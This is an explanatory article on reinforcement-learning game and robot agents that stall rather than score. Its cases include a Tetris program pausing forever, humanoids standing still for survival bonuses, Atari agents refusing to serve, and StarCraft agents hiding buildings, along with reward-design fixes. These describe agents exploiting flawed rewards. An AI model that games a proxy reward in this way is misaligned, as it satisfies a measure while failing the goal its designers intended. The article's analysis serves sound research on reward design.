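# Game-playing agents that survive without scoring, and how to tell learning from idle play

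## How a game becomes a training problem

Game-playing agents are computer programs that choose the moves in a game. Many learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and over many games comes to favour the actions that led to more reward. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II among the games in which such agents have reached or passed human performance. Other agents learn only to stay alive, to stall or to do nothing.

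A well-known early example of stalling comes from Tom Murphy's 2013 paper *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, which describes a method for automating games on the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s home console, without reinforcement learning. Murphy presented it on April Fools' Day at SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, with a disclaimer that the work was real. One of the games was Tetris, in which the player packs falling pieces into complete rows, which then vanish. The program stacked the pieces badly and cleared no rows. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused it and left it paused.

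In the first of the program's two stages, Murphy plays a game briefly while the program records the console's 2,048 bytes of memory. It then looks for memory locations, and ordered combinations of them, whose values tend to rise as he plays, on the assumption that winning always means increasing some number. The program uses a weighted set of these combinations to measure progress.

The second stage is a search. An emulator, software that imitates the console, lets the program save the state of the game, try some button presses, inspect the memory and return to the saved state. The program keeps 40 candidate "futures", sequences of input up to 800 frames long (about 13 seconds of play). It finds the next ten frames of input that lead to the best results across those futures, commits to them, and repeats the search.

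This program had no instruction to avoid losing. Murphy suggests that it piled up pieces quickly because each placement earns a few points, which looks like progress. His explanation for the pausing comes from his discussion of another game, Bubble Bobble, where he suggests that some memory values, such as the one that tracks the position in the music, probably keep increasing while the game is paused. The Tetris measure also seems to have included counters that increase on every frame. When the search could see a loss coming, a pause that kept a few numbers increasing could easily have rated higher than continuing to play. The program could pause because it built its inputs from Murphy's, and he had pressed the pause button to get through the menus.

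The program paused in Tetris and never unpaused, but pausing was useful in Bubble Bobble. There, it stayed paused for about a thousand frames until the search found a promising future, then unpaused and quickly killed three monsters.

The system did learn a little, since it raised the weight of short button sequences that seemed to have helped. During development, Tom Murphy sometimes saw the weight of "press no buttons" grow until every future the program considered consisted of waiting, so he limited the weights. But the program did not use rewards from many games to train a way of playing. It chose each move by a search in which it could undo whatever went wrong. The Tetris pause is therefore good evidence of what hard searching on a poor measure of progress can produce, but much weaker evidence about agents that learn. Describing those agents requires some new terms, which a single game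 of Pong is enough to illustrate.

### A game of Pong, step by step

Pong is a simplified version of table tennis with two paddles and one ball. A player scores a point when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle. In the version researchers use for training, which Farama Foundation's *Pong* documents, the computer controls the left paddle and the program being trained controls the right one. That program is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with, including the opponent, is its *environment*.

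At each step the agent receives an observation, here a colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels, and picks one of six *actions*. Two turn the controller's wheel, one in each direction, to move the paddle. One presses the fire button, and two combine firing with turning. The last is the *no-op*, which Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* define as "do nothing". When the agent picks it, the ball keeps moving, the step still counts, and the agent receives any reward due. In the current version of the environment each action lasts four frames, so at sixty frames a second the agent chooses about fifteen times a second.

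An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. The policy usually gives each possible action a probability. For example, when the ball is high and the paddle is low, it might move the paddle up 80 per cent of the time. "Always choose no-op" is also a policy, though a bad one for Pong.

An *episode* is one complete run of the task, here a game of Pong played to 21 points. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each step. In Pong, it is usually +1 when the ball passes the opponent, −1 when it passes the agent, and 0 on all other steps, so nearly all rewards are 0. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. An agent that loses 5–21 has a return of −16.

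Most training methods do not weigh all these rewards equally. They multiply each one by a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), for every step it lies in the future. Kevin Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview by a different Murphy, gives the return from step *t* onwards as

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + γ³*r*ₜ₊₃ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a point that the agent will win in four seconds (60 steps) is worth 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, now. A point twenty seconds away is worth about 0.05. The same arithmetic applies to losses: conceding a point at once costs 1, and conceding it four seconds later costs 0.55. Discounting therefore favours early wins and late defeats.

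Kevin Murphy also interprets γ as a guess about how long the interaction will last, as if each step had a probability of 1 − γ of being the last. On that reading, γ = 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of around 100 steps, or less than seven seconds of Pong. Setting γ to 1 removes the horizon, but in a game where the only reward comes at the end, it also removes any incentive to finish sooner. Murphy illustrates this with a tiny corridor that has a reward of 1 at one end. When γ = 1, an agent in the middle values steps towards the reward and steps away from it equally, because it can always get there later. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route is best.

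### Two ways for an episode to end

A game of Pong can stop because a player has reached 21 points, or because the agent has used up the steps the experimenter allowed, say 10,000, with the score at only 4–6. Gymnasium, the software library that Towers and colleagues describe, calls the first case termination and the second truncation.

*Termination* means the game reached a state that ends the episode, usually a success or failure. *Truncation* means a time limit stopped an episode that could have continued. OpenAI Gym, the library's predecessor, did not clearly separate the two.

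The difference matters because many training algorithms estimate the *value* of a situation, meaning the return the agent can expect from there on. After termination there are no further rewards, so the value is 0. After truncation the agent could have collected more rewards, so the algorithm should use its own estimate of the last situation's value. Suppose our Pong agent is about to win a point when the 10,000 steps run out. An algorithm that mistakes the cut-off for the end of the game will record that promising situation as having a value of 0.

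Whether an episode ends by termination or truncation can change how an agent plays. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line is a termination, the agent can take the last corner so fast that it would crash just beyond the line, since nothing after the line counts. If the race ends by truncation, the agent learns to drive as though more laps remained, which is slower and safer.

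Current software, such as the library presented in *Jaxnasium* (2026), still reports termination and truncation as separate signals. The library's environments restart automatically, so it also stores the last observation of each finished episode. After a truncation, the algorithm can then estimate a value from that observation. The distinction also matters for measuring survival, because an agent that reaches the time limit has neither won nor lost, and its survival time would have been longer under a longer limit.

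### Score, reward and goal

Three quantities in a game like this are easy to confuse, partly because they start out so close in Pong.

The displayed score is what the game shows on the screen, say 5–21. The reward is what the training algorithm receives, as defined by the experimenter. The intended goal is what the designer wants, presumably an agent that beats its opponent. Under the usual Pong reward, the undiscounted return over a whole game equals the difference between the two displayed scores, so the score and the reward agree. The goal differs a little from both, because an agent that improves from losing 3–21 to losing 19–21 raises its return from −18 to −2 but still loses every game.

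The quantities diverge faster once a designer adds to the reward. Because points are rare early in training, they might also reward the agent for something more frequent, for example by adding 0.1 each time its paddle hits the ball. Suppose the agent wins one game 21–10 and hits the ball 150 times, then loses another 2–21 but keeps the rallies going and hits the ball 600 times. The bonus raises the first game's return from +11 to +26 and the second's from −19 to +41. The scores and the designer's goal haven't changed, but training now favours the game the agent lost. Kevin Murphy gives a similar hypothetical about soccer, in which an agent rewarded for touching the ball learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

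Ball contact is a *proxy* here, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Time survived is another, and some designers reward it directly with a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every step on which the episode has not ended. Collecting this bonus without winning is not enough to show that an agent is reward hacking, meaning that it gains reward through a flaw in the reward.

Tom Murphy's Tetris program also had a gap between its goal and its measure of progress. The goal was to play Tetris well, but the program measured progress by a set of memory bytes that had risen while a human played. The software selected these bytes automatically, and they included a music counter that no one had chosen as a stand-in for success.

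### How trial and error changes a policy

In one common family of methods, called policy gradients, the policy is a neural network that turns the screen into probabilities for the six actions. The agent plays a batch of games, choosing its actions at random according to those probabilities. The algorithm then compares the return that followed each action with the normal return. If the return was better, the algorithm shifts the network's weights to make that action slightly more probable in similar situations, and if it was worse, slightly less. Then the agent plays another batch. This assigns credit crudely, because a good shot early in a rally that the agent goes on to lose can become less probable along with the mistakes that followed it. It takes a great many games for the good shot to become more probable overall.

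The procedure can only strengthen what the agent does. Suppose a policy has settled on holding the paddle against the bottom edge of the screen, where the ball never comes. Every game ends 0–21, for a return of −21, whatever small variations the agent tries. Moving up to meet the ball would improve the return, but the agent hasn't done so in any recorded game. Because the returns are all equal, the algorithm has no basis for reinforcing one choice over another, and someone or something has to produce the first hit before the agent can learn.

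Experimenters therefore build in *exploration*, which means deliberately trying actions that do not currently look best. The simplest method takes a random action with some small probability and the best-looking one otherwise. That might not be enough in our example, since one random move upward does not carry the paddle to the ball, and the next action is likely to take it back down. Kevin Murphy describes this dithering as a known weakness of the method and gives a simple remedy, which is to repeat a random action for several steps in a row. He also notes that, for many common kinds of policy, policy gradient methods provably converge to a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy may be far better.

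### What a training curve plots

Experimenters usually track progress on a training curve. The horizontal axis shows the amount of training so far, in steps or episodes, and the vertical axis shows a result per episode, most often the average return over recent games. For Pong under the plain reward, the curve starts close to −21 because random play loses almost every point. It crosses 0 when the agent wins as many points as it concedes, and it cannot rise above +21. A second curve from the same run can plot the average episode length, which directly measures how long the agent lasts.

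A single curve is weak evidence even about the quantity it plots, because two runs of the same program with different random numbers can turn out quite differently. Kevin Murphy warns that this variance makes it hard to draw valid conclusions from an experiment. One recommendation he passes on is to combine results from several runs and games using the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. This keeps one lucky run from inflating the average.

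A rise in game length doesn't by itself show what an agent has learned. Suppose a Pong agent's games grow from 1,000 steps to 10,000, or from about one minute of play to eleven. The agent may have become good enough to fight for every point, or it may return every ball by the safest route and never try to win a point. If the experimenter set the limit at 10,000 steps, game length can't rise any further, and nobody knows how these games would have ended.

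## When the reward pays for staying alive

If winning ends the game, it also ends any survival bonus, so the agent may earn more reward by prolonging the game. Whether winning gives a higher return depends on the size of the bonus, the reward for winning and the discount factor.

### The stalling threshold

Suppose the agent receives a bonus *c* on every step on which the game continues, and a reward *R* on the step on which it scores, which ends the game. An agent that survives forever without scoring has a return of

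*c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + … = *c*/(1 − γ)

An agent that survives for *k* steps and then scores collects *k* bonuses, followed by *R* discounted over *k* steps:

*c*(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) + γᵏ*R*

Subtracting the return from endless stalling leaves the advantage of scoring:

γᵏ(*R* − *c*/(1 − γ))

Because γᵏ is always positive, the sign depends only on whether *R* exceeds *c*/(1 − γ). If it does, the agent does best to score as soon as possible, and if *R* is below that threshold, it does better to stall. The delay *k* changes the size of the advantage but not which choice is better.

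With *c* = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.1/0.01 = 10. A reward of 1 for winning is ten times the bonus but far below this threshold. Winning at once brings a return of 1, stalling for 50 steps and then winning brings about 4.6, and never winning brings 10. To make winning worthwhile, the designer would have to raise the reward for it above 10 or cut the bonus below 0.01. Raising the discount factor γ to 0.999, so that the agent gives more weight to distant rewards, also raises the threshold to 100.

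Real training runs have time limits. If *H* steps remain and the algorithm treats the limit as the end of the game, stalling until then is worth *c*(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ). In the same example, this is about 6.3 with 100 steps left and 0.96 with ten. With 1,000 steps left it is 10 to three decimal places, so a limit that far off makes no practical difference.

A time limit also makes it possible to do better than pure stalling. An agent that can see the clock, and can score whenever it likes, should collect bonuses until the last step and then score. With 100 steps left and a win worth 1, this plan yields a return of about 6.7. An agent that can't see the clock can't time the final move. If the algorithm correctly treats the limit as a truncation, it counts the bonuses that a stalling agent would have collected after the cutoff, so the threshold goes back to 10.

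### Games that continue after a score

All of this assumes that scoring ends the game. If the agent can score and keep playing, it receives *R* and keeps its bonus, so it gains nothing by holding back unless trying to score risks its survival.

In some games, surviving and scoring are nearly the same activity. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, which disappear and give points when hit. Missing the ball costs a life. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a reward of +1 for every living step and 0 on death is enough to get a high score in Breakout. They therefore hid the ends of episodes from agents meant to learn from curiosity alone, because knowing when a game ended would have revealed much of the real reward. However, the survival reward works only if something launches the ball, since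 the ball does not appear until the player presses fire and an agent that never pressed it could survive indefinitely without playing.

Pong lies between these cases because only a player's 21st point ends the game. With a bonus of 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, an agent that leads 10–5 should take the next point and keep collecting the bonus. At 20–5, if it can keep a rally going indefinitely, it should refuse the winning point, which would give a reward of 1 but forfeit future bonuses with a discounted value of 10. An agent that knew the score could therefore play well for almost the whole game and stall only at the end.

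### Why designers pay for survival in Pong

Puebla and Doumas (2022) used these numbers in *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards*. Their program chose its actions based on relations between objects, such as whether the paddle was above or below the ball. The computer opponent follows the ball closely, which makes points rare early in training. Puebla and Doumas therefore added 0.1 to the reward on every step to encourage the agent to play for as long as possible. This is reasonable because returning the ball prolongs the game, so the bonus rewards that skill long before the agent can win points with it.

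The 20 training runs covered two versions of the program. In the final test, agents from 15 runs beat random play, and the best three won around 14 points per game. In five runs, the agent had earned only the bonus during training.

Those five runs are weak evidence of stalling, however. In the worst run, the program based some early decisions on the ball's direction instead of its position relative to the paddle, and the method had no way to undo them. That agent had failed to learn the game, rather than learned to prefer long rallies to points, and it still received the bonus. The program also could not have held back at 20 points, because the relations it used did not include the score.

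*Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of rewarding survival. The experiment trained Pong agents on rewards of 0 or 1 that depended only on the ball's position. One agent received 1 whenever the ball was between the paddles, so it was rewarded for keeping the ball in play and received nothing extra for winning a point. Another received 1 when the ball had passed the opponent, and a third received 1 in either case. The table gives averages over eight tests of 100,000 steps each, spread across training.

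| Where the ball earned a reward | Points won | Points lost | Steps per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the paddles | 86 | 466 | 187 |
| Past the opponent | 337 | 495 | 122 |
| Either | 180 | 370 | 187 |
| No training (random play) | 64 | 981 | 96 |

Rewarding the agent for keeping the ball in play taught it to defend. It lost fewer than half as many points as random play and made rallies last about twice as long, but it won only slightly more points. The agent that was also rewarded when the ball passed the opponent kept the ball in play just as long and won twice as many points. These figures are rough because the first agent's tests ranged from 48 to 163 points won, and a similar agent, rewarded as long as neither player scored, averaged 145. Both still won far fewer points than the agent rewarded only for getting the ball past the opponent.

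### Simulated robots that stand still

The best-documented cases come from simulated robots learning to walk. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used a standard set of these tasks, including Humanoid-v1, in which a human-shaped body has to move forward. The body receives a reward of 5 on every step until it falls, in addition to its other rewards, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A body that stands still for all 1,000 steps therefore receives 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright.

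One training method makes small random changes to a policy's weights, measures the return after each change, and shifts the weights towards the changes that gave the highest returns. On tasks with a survival bonus, it found policies that stood still for a thousand steps.

Standing still was probably a local optimum, as Mania and colleagues suggest. A body that tries to walk and falls at step 100 loses 900 bonuses, worth 4,500 in total, in exchange for a few steps of progress. Almost any small change to a policy that stands still lowers the return, so the method leaves the policy where it is. The stalling threshold does not explain why the body stands still, because walking does not end the episode. A walking body keeps its bonus and also earns a reward for moving forward, and the best policies they eventually found for this task averaged more than 11,500.

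Mania and colleagues subtracted the survival bonus from the reward during training and put it back when they tested the finished policies. That got the robots moving, but in a hundred training runs with different random seeds, some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

The survival bonus had also made some earlier benchmarks easier than they looked. Researchers often compare methods by how many episodes each one needs to reach a threshold return. Published studies had used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 for this task, but a humanoid can pass 2,500 without taking a step. Mania and colleagues set their threshold at 6,000.

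They guess that the bonus was meant for policies that choose their actions partly at random. Such a policy keeps the body moving even if it has learned nothing, so it is less likely to settle into standing still. Their own policies always chose the same action in the same situation.

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, ten times each, and left the bonus out during testing. With a bonus of 5, the walker balanced and never stepped forward. With no bonus, it fell forward, since a fall briefly produces forward speed, which also earns reward. The default bonus of 1 gave by far the best results.

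This seems to contradict Mania and colleagues, who got their robots walking by removing the bonus. But the two groups used different simulators and very different training methods. Reda and colleagues used TD3, which trains neural networks and explores by adding noise to the actions, while Mania and colleagues changed the policy's weights without adding noise to its actions. Together, the results suggest that a bonus can be too large or too small, and that the right size depends on the body, the rest of the reward and the training method.

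A policy is also more likely to settle into standing still when standing is easy. In most of these tasks, the policy sets the force at each joint directly, so it has to keep correcting its balance. Reda and colleagues also tried letting the policy choose target angles for the joints, with a simple controller supplying the forces. A single fixed set of angles can then hold the body upright, and training got stuck in standing postures more often. To deal with this, they kept the bonus the same but started the walker in a wide range of poses until it had learned a basic gait, then switched to the usual starting position.

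### Survival bonuses in 2026

Robot designers still use survival bonuses. *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained walking controllers for three humanoid robots, including two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas. The robot receives a reward of 30 per step for survival, to discourage it from ending an episode early and to keep the total reward positive. It receives at most 10 per step for following the operator's commands, with 5 for the right speed and direction and 5 for the right rate of turn.

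By a rough calculation, such a reward could lead an untrained robot to stand still rather than risk a fall. If the command is to walk straight ahead at one metre per second, a robot that obeys collects 40 per step, ignoring the smaller penalties. One that stands still collects about 35, because it is turning at the commanded rate of zero. With their discount factor of 0.99, standing still forever is worth about 3,500. Walking is worth more only if the robot falls less often than about once in 700 steps, or 14 seconds at 50 steps per second.

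Yet these robots learned to walk, both in simulation and on hardware, probably because Zhang and colleagues first trained the policy to copy recordings of human movement and only then to follow arbitrary commands. By then it could already walk without falling, so obeying a command to walk carried little risk. A large survival bonus is most dangerous when the robot has to learn to walk by trial and error, falling along the way.

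A reward function can also encourage survival without an explicit survival term. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small humanoid robot to cross stepping stones and narrow beams. Early versions tended to stop in front of obstacles to avoid falling. The reward function has no constant survival bonus, but it rewards the robot for keeping its torso upright and for turning at the commanded rate. A robot told to go straight ahead can earn both rewards while standing in front of a gap.

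Chen and colleagues solved the problem by adding a bonus for moving forward at roughly the commanded speed, with enough leeway for the robot to slow down at an obstacle. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a similar remedy for a robot in a maze, which might otherwise stand still to avoid penalties for hitting the walls. The robot receives 0.02 for every step on which it moves forward faster than five centimetres per second. A robot can earn bonuses like these without making progress, so the maze robot receives much larger rewards for advancing along the route and reaching the goal.

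### Charging for time

A designer can also discourage stalling by subtracting a small amount, *d*, from the agent's reward at each step or turn. If there is a survival bonus, this penalty reduces it, and the stalling threshold falls to (*c* − *d*)/(1 − γ).

*Reward Shaping* (2026) is a developer's account of a hobby project to train an agent on Slay the Spire 2. In this game the player fights monsters by playing cards from a hand, and the monsters attack when the player ends the turn. At first the reward depended only on whether the agent won or lost, and after thousands of fights it was still playing more or less at random. The next version penalized the agent for losing health and rewarded it for killing enemies. It won 40 to 50 per cent of fights, but the fights lasted more than 40 turns, where a reasonable player would need five or six. The agent played every card it could, including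 useless ones, to delay the attack at the end of the turn.

That reward included nothing for survival itself. The agent stalled because it lost health when it ended a turn and there was no penalty for taking longer. Stalling worked poorly, since harmful effects built up over the long fights and often killed the agent.

The third version subtracted 0.01 from the reward for each turn. Fights fell to between four and eight turns, and the agent won 70 to 85 per cent of them. But the developer had changed other parts of the reward at the same time. A win now added between 1 and 2, depending on the agent's remaining health, a loss subtracted 1, and the penalty for damage was different. The results therefore don't show how much the turn penalty contributed. It was small, since 40 turns subtracted 0.4, as much as losing a fifth of the agent's health. The penalty applied when the agent ended a turn,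 which it had been putting off, so it discouraged long fights but not playing useless cards within a turn.

Too large a penalty per step causes the opposite problem. Burda and colleagues note that if the rewards are negative, an agent will try to end the episode as quickly as it can. Suppose the reward is −0.1 for every step, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and γ is 0.99. Playing forever has a return of −10, so losing immediately, with a return of −1, is better. A win after 19 steps has a return of about −0.91, but a win after 20 steps has a return just below −1, so an agent that needs 20 steps or more to win does better by losing immediately.

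If the penalty is 0.01 instead, playing on forever is worth −1, the same as losing at once, and any win is better than either. In general, the agent has no reason to lose on purpose as long as *d*/(1 − γ) is no larger than the penalty for losing, which is the stalling threshold with the signs reversed.

A survival bonus can accidentally become a penalty. *PhySA* (2026) applied the reward from Humanoid-v5, a later version of the task that Mania and colleagues used, to the Unitree G1, a smaller robot. The reward treated the robot as standing only if its body was at least 1.1 metres high. The G1 stands at 0.793 metres, so it never received the bonus and instead lost 10 on every step, however well it stood. If a fall ends the episode, a reward like that makes falling over immediately the best move. After the researchers scaled the height threshold to the G1's body, the robot received the bonus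 on about 94 per cent of steps.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Bonuses and charges both alter which policy is best, and the designer has to hope that they do so in the right direction. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of extra reward that avoids this, known as *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which expresses roughly how promising it is. When the agent moves from situation *s* to situation *s*′, it receives the extra reward

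*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

In Pong, the potential might increase as the paddle gets closer to the ball's height. The agent then gains reward by moving towards the ball and loses reward by moving away, so it gets guidance on every step, even before it wins a point.

The extra rewards cancel out over an episode. On the first step the agent receives γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀). On the second it receives γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁), which discounting multiplies by γ, so the terms in Φ(*s*₁) cancel. The same happens at every later step. If the potential is zero once the game has ended, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

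An ordinary survival bonus takes this form once a reward is added to the step that ends the game. Suppose the potential is −10 in every situation while the game is running and 0 afterwards, with γ = 0.99. Each step on which the game continues then earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1, the same bonus as before. The step that ends the game earns 0 + 10 = 10, which is exactly the stalling threshold. The agent no longer loses anything by winning, because the final reward makes up for the bonuses it gives up.

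That correction has to be applied whenever an episode ends, including in defeat. The corrected bonus therefore gives the agent no new reason to stay alive, and a designer who wants one has to accept some change in the agent's objective. The guarantee also covers only which policy is best, not which one training will find. Even with a shaped reward, a robot that has learned to stand still could keep doing so if every small change to its policy makes it fall.

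## When doing nothing is safer than trying to win

An agent can also settle into doing nothing when its reward follows the rules of the game and includes no bonus for survival. In many games a player can lose points as well as win them, so an agent that loses most of the points it plays gets a higher total reward if it can avoid playing.

### The cost of serving

Suppose a tennis agent has to press a button to serve, and the game waits until it does. The agent receives +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. If it wins a point it has served with probability *p*, serving brings an average reward of

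*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

Refusing to serve scores 0, so serving is better only if the agent wins more than half of its points. A beginner that wins one point in ten averages −0.8 per serve, so at that skill level it does best by never serving. With practice it might win nine points in ten and average 0.8 per serve, but it gets no practice if it never serves.

Training can lead an agent to stop serving. If the agent serves with probability *q* when it has the chance, and wins the rally that follows with probability *p*, its average reward is *q*(2*p* − 1). As *q* rises, this average changes at a rate of 2*p* − 1. For the beginner, with *p* = 0.1, that rate is −0.8, so training makes serving less likely. As *p* rises, the average changes at a rate of 2*q*, so training also favours better play in the rallies, but this effect weakens as the agent serves less. The rate is 1 when the agent serves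 half the time, 0.1 when *q* has fallen to 0.05, and 0 when the agent never serves.

The outcome depends on which happens first. If *p* passes 0.5 while the agent is still serving, training starts to favour serving, and the agent can go on to learn tennis. If *q* gets close to 0 first, the agent has reached a local optimum, since serving slightly more often would lower its return. In a hard game, the second outcome is more likely, because the agent has to learn where to stand and when to swing to win rallies, but only has to stop pressing a button to avoid losing them.

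An agent can avoid losing by doing nothing only if the game doesn't progress until the player acts. In Pong the ball keeps coming, so an agent that does nothing loses 0–21.

### Tennis and Pitfall

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes two games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, in which agents learn to do nothing. In Tennis, the agents do not serve. The other game is Pitfall, in which an explorer looks for treasure in a jungle full of hazards. In both games, random exploration brings far more penalties than rewards. Random play scores −23.92 in Tennis, where losing every point of a six-game set would give −24, and −265 in Pitfall. A time limit does not solve the problem, because an agent that waits for the limit still scores 0.

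*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) compares several DeepMind agents on 57 Atari games. MuZero learns a model of the game and uses it to plan. R2D2 has a memory and learns from many copies of the game at once. NGU (Never Give Up) is based on R2D2 and adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agent57 is an improved version of NGU. The table shows their scores in Tennis and Pitfall, and in Skiing, where the cause of failure is different.

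| Player | Tennis | Pitfall | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −23.8 | −229 | −17,098 |
| Average human | −8.3 | 6,464 | −4,337 |
| MuZero | 0.0 | 0 | −29,968 |
| R2D2 | 7.9 | 0 | −17,798 |
| NGU | 11.1 | 15,334 | −24,271 |
| Agent57 | 23.8 | 18,756 | −4,203 |

MuZero scored zero in Tennis, which is better than the average human score. An agent that never served would also score zero, but the score alone does not show how MuZero played. Researchers often rescale Atari scores so that random play counts as 0 per cent and the human baseline as 100 per cent. On that scale, a score of zero in Tennis is about 154 per cent. Badia and colleagues count MuZero as better than the human baseline on 51 of the 57 games, including Tennis. The exceptions are Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Skiing, Solaris and Venture. In Pitfall, where a competent player can collect thousands of points,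 a score of zero is only 3 per cent.

The two games also differ in what it took to get agents to play. In Pitfall, an agent may need hundreds of actions to reach its first treasure. Badia and colleagues tested five versions of R2D2 without a novelty reward, including one with a much higher discount factor and one that learned from longer sequences of play. None averaged more than 0, while all five versions of NGU and Agent57, each with a novelty reward, averaged well above it. This is good evidence that poor exploration kept the agents at zero. However, the novelty reward did not work reliably. NGU averaged 15,334, with a spread of 15,107 between runs.

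Agents could learn Tennis without a novelty reward. A version of R2D2 with a different learning rule scored a perfect 24 in every run. The original R2D2 averaged 7.9 over three runs, with a spread of 11.4. One run that won nearly every point and two that finished near zero would give almost exactly these figures. If that is what happened, the same program with the same reward learned to play in one run and to avoid playing in the other two, as expected from the serving calculation.

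An agent that learns to play may first spend a long time scoring below zero. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 scored −18.3 in Tennis after one billion frames, about 18 points less than it would have scored by never serving. After 90 billion frames, it scored 23.4. The paper's own agent, MEME, reached 23.2 after only 200 million frames, so by 2022 the best agents no longer needed long to learn the game.

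### Playing for a tie in StarCraft II

A tie can protect an agent just as an unplayed point can. In the strategy game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies, and a player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. In their paper *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) introduced software for training agents on the game and used it to test some standard methods.

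Vinyals and colleagues trained agents to play the full game against the easiest of its built-in computer opponents. An agent received a reward only at the end of each game: 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The software ended the game in a tie after 30 minutes. The researchers tried three neural networks, training each 100 times with varying settings. Each run lasted 600 million steps, at about three actions per second of play, which is enough for more than 100,000 full-length games.

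No agent learned to win a single game, but the most successful one learned to avoid constant losses. The agents played as Terran, a faction whose buildings can lift off the ground and move. This agent flew its buildings out of the enemy's range. The opponent had to destroy every building to win, which was then hard to do within 30 minutes. Unlike refusing to serve, this was active stalling that the agent had to learn.

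As in tennis, an agent that fights and wins with probability *w* has an expected reward of 2*w* − 1, so a certain tie is better unless the agent wins more than half the time. A designer could change this by making a tie worth less. If a tie is worth *t*, fighting is better when *w* is greater than (1 + *t*)/2, so at *t* = −0.5 the agent needs only a better than 25 per cent chance of winning.

Counting a tie as a loss would probably not have helped these agents, whose chance of winning was close to zero. Every game would have brought −1, and they would have had nothing to learn from. To win, an agent had to gather resources, put up the right buildings, train an army, find the enemy and destroy its base. At each step it chose from about 300 kinds of action, many of which also needed a location on the screen. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the whole sequence even once.

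Vinyals and colleagues trained other agents with a reward given throughout the game, equal to the change in StarCraft II's running score. This score adds up a player's current resources, completed research, and the units and buildings it has or is constructing. Mining minerals raises the score and losing units lowers it, but spending minerals on a soldier leaves it unchanged because the soldier's value replaces that of the minerals.

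These agents became passive for a different reason. A player starts with a few workers that are already mining, so the score rises from the beginning. Most of the agents kept those workers mining and built nothing else. Any order that took a worker away from the minerals would have immediately reduced their reward.

This was not the best way to raise the score, since extra workers would have mined more. In a smaller test that rewarded only collecting resources, the best of the three networks learned to produce additional workers and averaged 3,978, while the other two averaged about 3,350. A DeepMind game tester of novice standard averaged 6,880. The agents trained on the running score therefore neither maximized that score nor won.

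Vinyals and colleagues suggested that agents might need other sources of information, such as recordings of human games. They released a large collection of these recordings and trained networks on 800,000 games to predict what the players would do. Toromanoff and colleagues note that by 2019 AlphaStar, a later DeepMind agent, had beaten the professional StarCraft II player MaNa.

### Putting off a loss

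Discounting can give an agent a reason to delay a defeat it cannot avoid. A loss *T* steps from now is worth −γᵀ. With γ = 0.99, a loss 100 steps away is worth −0.37, and a loss 500 steps away is worth −0.007. An agent that holds out for the extra 400 steps avoids nearly all of the discounted penalty for losing, even though its chance of winning is still zero.

With discounting, delaying a loss can be better than taking a good chance of winning. Suppose the agent can either attack, which decides the game in 100 steps, or hide, which certainly loses in 500. If the attack succeeds with probability *w*, it is worth 0.37(2*w* − 1), and hiding is worth −0.007. The agent should attack only if its chance of winning is above 49 per cent. With γ = 0.999, the required chance falls to about 17 per cent. Without discounting, hiding is worth −1, and any chance of winning makes the attack worthwhile.

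The StarCraft II agent that moved its buildings may have benefited from delaying a loss as well as from the tie. With γ = 0.99, lifting buildings that would otherwise fall in 100 steps raises the value of the position from −0.37 to almost 0, even if the enemy finds them three minutes later. So the result does not show that the agent was playing specifically for a tie.

Skiing is a better-documented case. The player skis downhill through a series of gates, and the score is a negative number that grows with the time taken. The game adds five seconds for each missed gate, but only at the finish. According to *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021), when γ is too low, taking longer to finish raises the value of the early part of the run because it delays the penalty. Longer runs also put more steps between a missed gate and its penalty, so it is harder for the agent to learn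 that missing the gate was a mistake, and it would need an even higher γ to learn the game. The paper estimates that γ must be at least about 0.998 for effective learning, and warns that progress may stall even then.

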